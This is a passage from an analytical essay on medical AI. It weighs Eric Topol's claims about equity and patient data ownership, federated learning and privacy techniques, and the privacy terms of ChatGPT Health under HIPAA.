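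Although waiting times did not get noticeably longer, the comparison also does not show whether the additional patients referred completed therapy or recovered. Wigmore, writing for City, University of London, reports a similar caution from Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing who wrote a commentary on the study. The researchers also had an interest in the result. In their own account of the work, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, they call the product "our digital front door".

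### Does it take an equitable purpose?

The chatbot is an awkward example for Topol's claim that projects succeed when equity is their purpose from the outset. An earlier study, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, written partly by the chatbot's developers, presented it largely as a way to save clinicians time. Its makers may also have cared about equity. But patients' comments suggest that the chatbot helped minorities partly for reasons that had little to do with its intended users. Nonbinary people were more likely to mention that no human was involved, and Black and Asian people were more likely to say it had helped them realise they needed treatment. A convenient, private form might therefore narrow a gap even if its makers had only wanted to save time.

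The Nairobi study offers a better test, because Penda's purpose stayed the same while its methods changed. In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good suggestions. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically. In its first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which may have been due to chance, and clinicians left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them. The 13% reduction came after Penda made the software faster, appointed clinicians to coach their colleagues, and began showing clinicians how their responses to warnings compared with others'.

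A clinic with the same good intentions but without Penda's managers and data staff might have stopped at the 4%. Bilal Mateen, one of the leaders of the later Kenyan trial, told GeekWire that most diagnostic tools of this kind get stuck in pilot studies without proving their value. Researchers have less reason to publish those pilots, and journalists have less reason to write about them, so Topol is unlikely to hear about many of them, and the projects that become well known will mostly be successes.

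## Legal and technical analysis of who controls medical data

Most medical AI is trained on records held by hospitals and insurers, and patients often have no say in this use. American patients have a right to see and copy their records, but providers usually control them. Topol has argued for more than ten years that patients should own their data.

A patient who says she wants to "own" her MRI scan could mean several things. She may want a copy to show another doctor. She may want to control how others use the scan, such as by refusing to let a company train a model on it. Or she may want a share of the money if the model sells. Getting one of these doesn't guarantee the others, because data are easy to copy. If the hospital sends her the scan, it keeps its own copy, and having hers doesn't let her control how the hospital uses it.

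### Topol's case for ownership

At a San Diego conference in 2015, Topol argued that patients should have their medical data because they pay for it, according to Xconomy's *Topol Calls on Healthcare Industry to "Emancipate" Patient Data* (2015). He called ownership a civil right and asked why a doctor should own information about somebody else's body. He was open to co-ownership but did not explain how it would work.

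In September 2015, Topol and Leonard Kish, a patient, proposed in Nature Biotechnology that each person own their medical data and keep them in one place. As iMedicalApps reported, they complained that records were scattered across many databases and that some providers and record vendors blocked access to them. They suggested two possible models, the technology behind bitcoin and Healthbank, a Swiss service that its users own. Iltifat Husain, a doctor who commented on the article, agreed that patients needed more access but thought Kish and Topol had blamed the wrong people. In his view, doctors also hate waiting for another hospital's records, and the main culprits are the vendors, who profit from systems that don't share records.

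A year later, Topol and John Wilbanks, of the research non-profit Sage Bionetworks, published a commentary in Nature, "Stop the privatization of health data". It moved on from holding data, the main subject of Topol's article with Kish, to controlling them. Topol and Wilbanks feared that data from phones and sensors would end up in private, closed systems, according to *Viewpoint* in Becker's Hospital Review. Gizmodo Australia quotes their warning of a future in which technology companies "trade people's disease profiles, unbeknown to them". The first step they proposed, MedCity News reports, was to let the people who produce the data decide how others use them.

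In 2017 Topol and two employees of the Mitre Corporation, Katherine Mikk and Harry Sleeper, wrote in JAMA about how to move ownership of medical data from providers to patients. According to Chief Healthcare Executive, the benefits they expected included less wasted time for clinicians, better self-care and fewer repeated tests. A complete and usable copy of the record would deliver all of these benefits, whoever owned the record.

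Topol also argues that ownership would make data safer. In his 2019 review, he called for new models of ownership, secure platforms and legislation, and pointed to Estonia. According to Fry's *Who Should Own Your Health Data?* (2019), he told a conference that April that American records were vulnerable because health systems kept them on massive servers. He wanted patients to hold their data in the smallest possible units, and called patient ownership "the only solution". A thief who broke into one patient's storage would get one record instead of a million, but this benefit comes from splitting up the data and would disappear if everyone's records sat on one platform. In his 2026 essay, Topol wrote more cautiously that ownership "could lead to improvement".

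### New Hampshire and Estonia

Topol's American model is New Hampshire, which he described in 2015 as the only state where people own their medical records. Kish and Topol added that doctors and hospitals own the data in the other 49. That is too simple, because Healthcare IT Today's *Physician Calls For Widespread Patient Data Ownership* (2016) lists ten states, including New York and Pennsylvania, that in mid-2015 had no law establishing whether patients or providers owned medical records.

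New Hampshire law deems the medical information in a provider's records to be the patient's property. But the provider keeps the records, and the law entitles the patient to a copy, which patients in other states can also get. Calling the information property might help a patient in court, but it doesn't give her control over what the hospital does with its own copy.

Topol's other model is Estonia, where, he said in 2019, every citizen owns their medical data and a blockchain stores them. Estonia actually uses blockchain technology to detect tampering and keeps the records elsewhere. Understanding Patient Data's *Estonia* (2025) reports that patients can hide information, or restrict it to one type of professional or one person, but cannot edit it. This control over who sees a record goes further than an American access right, but an owner could normally alter their property too. There is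 a good medical reason to stop patients from editing their records, because a doctor who prescribes a drug needs to know that nobody has deleted an allergy.

Estonia may therefore be a better model than Topol's description suggests, because it gives patients much of the control he wants without needing to settle who owns the data. Eric Lefkofsky, who runs the health data company Tempus, raised a problem at the same conference that Estonia's model does not solve. He agreed patients should own their data, but said it was unclear what they could do with it while American health systems could not transfer records to each other.

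### Is property the right tool?

Rumbold and Pierscionek (2016) replied to Kish and Topol in a letter, *Why patients shouldn't "own" their medical records*. They began by arguing that data are not legally property, so nobody can own or steal them.

In *Patient data ownership* (2021), Liddell, Simon and Lucassen found the position in English law less certain. In *Boardman v Phipps*, Lord Upjohn said that information is generally not property, but other judges were more willing to treat it as property, and later courts have left the question open. In any case, Topol wants new laws, so the present law can't settle whether his proposal is good.

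Liddell and colleagues think treating medical data as property would work badly. Property usually lets an owner exclude other people, sell or divide what they own, and enforce their rights against anyone. These rights are easier to apply to a car than to a medical record. A patient describes her symptoms, a doctor examines her, a laboratory tests her blood and someone interprets the results, so several people help create the record. The record may also describe relatives. If two sisters carry the same genetic variant and one sells her genome, she reveals something about the other.

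Existing property rights in information mostly favour institutions. A doctor may have copyright in the way she arranges her notes, and an organisation that invests in a database may own rights in it. Liddell and colleagues imagine patients in a trial of a heart drug who tell their doctor that their eczema has improved. If the drug turns out to treat eczema, the patent belongs to the inventor, and the patients get no share.

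Patient ownership could change that, but owners can also waive their rights. After the Nature commentary with Wilbanks appeared, a co-founder of the genetic testing company 23andMe welcomed it on the company's blog and told customers that "the data is yours". Liddell and colleagues note that by 2018 the company's terms reportedly included a "Waiver of Property Rights". A law could forbid such waivers, but the patient's right would then look more like a privacy protection than ordinary ownership.

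Rumbold and Pierscionek also rejected the claim that trusted exchange of data requires ownership, arguing that it requires enforceable contracts. But a contract binds only its parties. If a hospital shares a patient's data with one company and a second company obtains them improperly, the patient has no contract with the second company. A patient who owned the data would have a claim against it, which is probably the best legal argument for Topol's proposal. Liddell and colleagues would instead use regulation similar to the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, which limits how organisations may use and pass on personal data. Such rules can apply to the second company without making the data anyone's property. Their proposal would also require record systems to work together, which directly addresses Lefkofsky's complaint.

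In *Patient Data Ownership*, Contreras, Rumbold and Pierscionek (2018) raised similar doubts in response to the JAMA article. They warned health systems against expanding data use agreements, which set the terms for using data, in ways that gave individuals "property-like control".

Part of the disagreement may be about words. Liddell and colleagues suggest that people who say "my data" often mean that they feel closely connected to the data, as when they say "my university". *'It's not something you can take in your hands'*, an interview study of Swiss health data experts, found that those who said patients own their data tended to treat this as self-evident, while those who favoured the organisations that process the data could point to the work involved. Topol does give reasons for patient ownership, but his argument that patients have paid for their data is weaker in Britain, where taxpayers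 fund most care.

On practical grounds, Rumbold and Pierscionek feared that patient ownership would make it harder to assemble large collections of records for research, much of which uses records with names removed or replaced by codes. They accepted that ownership might suit the United States, where providers sometimes pay for access to their own patients' data, but thought it would be a hindrance in a national system like the NHS. Kish and Topol expected ownership to make more data available for research. Who is right depends largely on how many patients, and which ones, would agree to share their data.

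### Who agrees to share

Suppose a health system has records of 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, and asks them all for permission to train a model on their data. If 70% of group A and 40% of group B agree, the training data will include 5,600 people from A and 800 from B. Group B's share falls from 20% of the patients to 12.5% of the training data. The knee study showed that a model can perform worse for a group missing from its training data, so a consent policy intended to be fair could make the model less fair.

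The skew comes from the difference between the two groups' rates of agreement. If only 40% of each group agreed, the dataset would shrink to 4,000 people, but B would still make up 20% of it. If ownership increased trust in group B and 80% of its members agreed, while A stayed at 70%, B's share would rise to about 22%. The effect of ownership on bias therefore depends on which group's trust it increases.

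Developers can correct the proportions by counting each of B's records 1.75 times as heavily as each of A's, but this adds no new patients. It also can't correct for differences between the people who refused and those who agreed. For example, if people who distrust hospitals tend to seek care late, the most advanced cases in group B will be missing, and nobody could tell this from the remaining records.

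### Federated learning and "It Takes a Planet"

Topol's largest plan for medical data is global. In August 2019 he and Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and investor in Chinese technology companies, published "It Takes a Planet" in Nature Biotechnology. The US government had ordered iCarbonX, a Chinese AI company, to give up its majority stake in the American company PatientsLikeMe. According to *US and China should collaborate, not compete, to bring AI to healthcare* (2019), Topol and Lee called the order misguided. They wrote that Chinese companies and academics already had "unfettered access to personal health data" and that American companies would need data on a similar scale. This argument fits poorly with Topol's statement four months earlier that patient ownership was the only solution, because ownership is supposed to prevent unfettered access.

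In his Dædalus essay, Topol describes the plan as a collection of health data on billions of people. A doctor could use it to find a patient's "digital twins", the people most similar to the patient, and see what happened to them. When asked in The Batch's *A Visionary Doctor Prescribes AI* how such a system could protect privacy, Topol recommended "federated and homomorphic computing" and said no country would have to hand over its data.

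Federated learning trains a shared model without moving patient records. A coordinator sends the same starting model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, which changes the model's internal settings, and sends back only the changes. The coordinator averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends out the new model for another round, until the model stops improving. For example, if one setting starts at 0.50, a hospital with 6,000 records raises it to 0.60, and a hospital with 2,000 lowers it to 0.40, the new value is (6,000 × 0.60 + 2,000 × 0.40) ÷ 8,000, or 0.55.

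Google showed in 2017 how federated learning could teach Android keyboards new words, and by May 2019 the French start-up Owkin had connected more than 30 hospitals and research centres, according to Axios' *The rise of privacy preserving AI* (2019). *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review from November 2026, still describes federated learning as an emerging method for that disease, even though the disease is so rare that no single hospital sees many cases.

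The method removes the need for a central store of records, an obvious target for thieves. But a trained model can still reveal information about the people whose records were used to train it. An attacker may be able to work out whether a particular person was in the training data. If every patient in the data had HIV, finding that someone was included reveals their diagnosis. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* (2026) cites evidence that even models trained on small datasets can leak sensitive information.

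One defence, differential privacy, adds random noise so that no single record has much visible effect on the model. *Multimodal artificial intelligence and machine learning in oncology* (2026) reports that applying it strictly makes models perform worse. Performance is likely to drop most for small groups, because they have fewer records to outweigh the noise.

Homomorphic encryption, the other technique Topol mentioned, lets a computer do calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Truly privacy-preserving federated analytics for precision medicine with multiparty homomorphic encryption* (2021) presents a system that accurately reproduced two published medical studies without revealing any intermediate data. The system protects what hospitals send to each other, but whoever receives the final result can still try to infer private data from it.

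Finding digital twins is harder than training a model. Federated learning produces a single model that summarises everyone's data, but a search for twins must compare one patient with individual records around the world. Either those records or the patient's details must be sent elsewhere, so the search would also need encryption or similar protection.

Federated learning also does not settle the question of consent. A hospital can take part without asking its patients, and a patient's record can help train a model she objects to without leaving the building. Topol's assurance that no country need hand over its data does not address individual patients, who are the subject of his ownership proposal. Federated learning could be combined with individual ownership, since Google's keyboards learned on people's own phones. Patients who held their records could choose whether to join each project,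 but their choices could then skew the data in the way described above.

### ChatGPT Health

Unlike federated learning, which keeps records where they are, ChatGPT Health invites patients to share their records with OpenAI. The company announced the service in January 2026 and opened it to American adults in July. Users can connect their hospital records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT draws on to answer their questions. The service is a useful test of patient control because patients choose to share their data. In his essay, Topol describes people entering their lab results into chatbots as a sign of growing empowerment, but adds that nobody has objective data on the benefits and harms.

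HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, regulates hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors. It does not cover data that people generate elsewhere, such as in a phone app, as Jennifer Oliva explains in an article that Techdirt republished as *RFK Jr. Wants Your Medical Records* (2026). When a patient sends her records to a chatbot company, HIPAA typically stops protecting that copy, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told Harvard Law Today. OpenAI says on its help page *Health in ChatGPT* that the service does not offer a Business Associate Agreement, the contract under which a company takes on HIPAA duties when it handles records for a hospital. OpenAI sells hospitals and clinicians separate products that support compliance with HIPAA.

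In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertising. It gives the records extra encryption and deletes them within 30 days after a user disconnects the source. Details already in a conversation remain until the user deletes it.

Cohen warned that companies can change their terms, and OpenAI has already changed how the service works. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described health conversations as "compartmentalized". But more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the special health area, so in July OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation. By default, it asked permission first. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". That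 option appears after "Allow read actions" in the list, so ChatGPT presumably no longer asks most new users before it reads their records. Users who know about the setting can still choose "Always ask".

The privacy group EPIC (unrelated to the record vendor Epic) reproduces a more alarming account in *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA*. It says that a hospital cannot sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, but no federal rule stops OpenAI from doing so. This slightly overstates the difference. Oliva points out that even HIPAA allows some surprising sharing and sales, and Cohen says that fraud and contract law, and some state privacy laws, may apply to chatbot companies. A patient might therefore have a claim if OpenAI broke its promise about advertising, but she would have much less protection if OpenAI changed the promise first.

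Even if a patient owned her records and connected them to ChatGPT, HIPAA would not protect the copy OpenAI held, because the law does not cover OpenAI. Ownership might help her against a stranger who obtained the data from OpenAI, but a privacy law that covered health data regardless of who held them would protect her against both OpenAI and the stranger.

Patients who control their records can also easily share too much. Cohen notes that a doctor who refers a woman with a breast lump to a surgeon sends the scans and relevant history, but leaves out a psychiatric record from ten years ago. A patient who connects all her records doesn't filter them this way. The records may also contain other people's prejudices. Cohen's example is a Black patient with sickle cell disease, which causes agonising pain, whose notes describe him as "drug-seeking". An experienced doctor might recognise the bias,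 but Cohen worries that a language model would repeat it. ChatGPT users can correct the conditions listed in their health profile, but not the hospital's own notes.

Cohen contrasts these services with All of Us, which publishes its terms and is accountable to the public. With chatbots, he says, both control and benefits are private, and companies have no duty to share what they learn. For now, OpenAI's promise not to train on connected records limits how much it can learn from them, but it also prevents those records from making its models' training data more representative.
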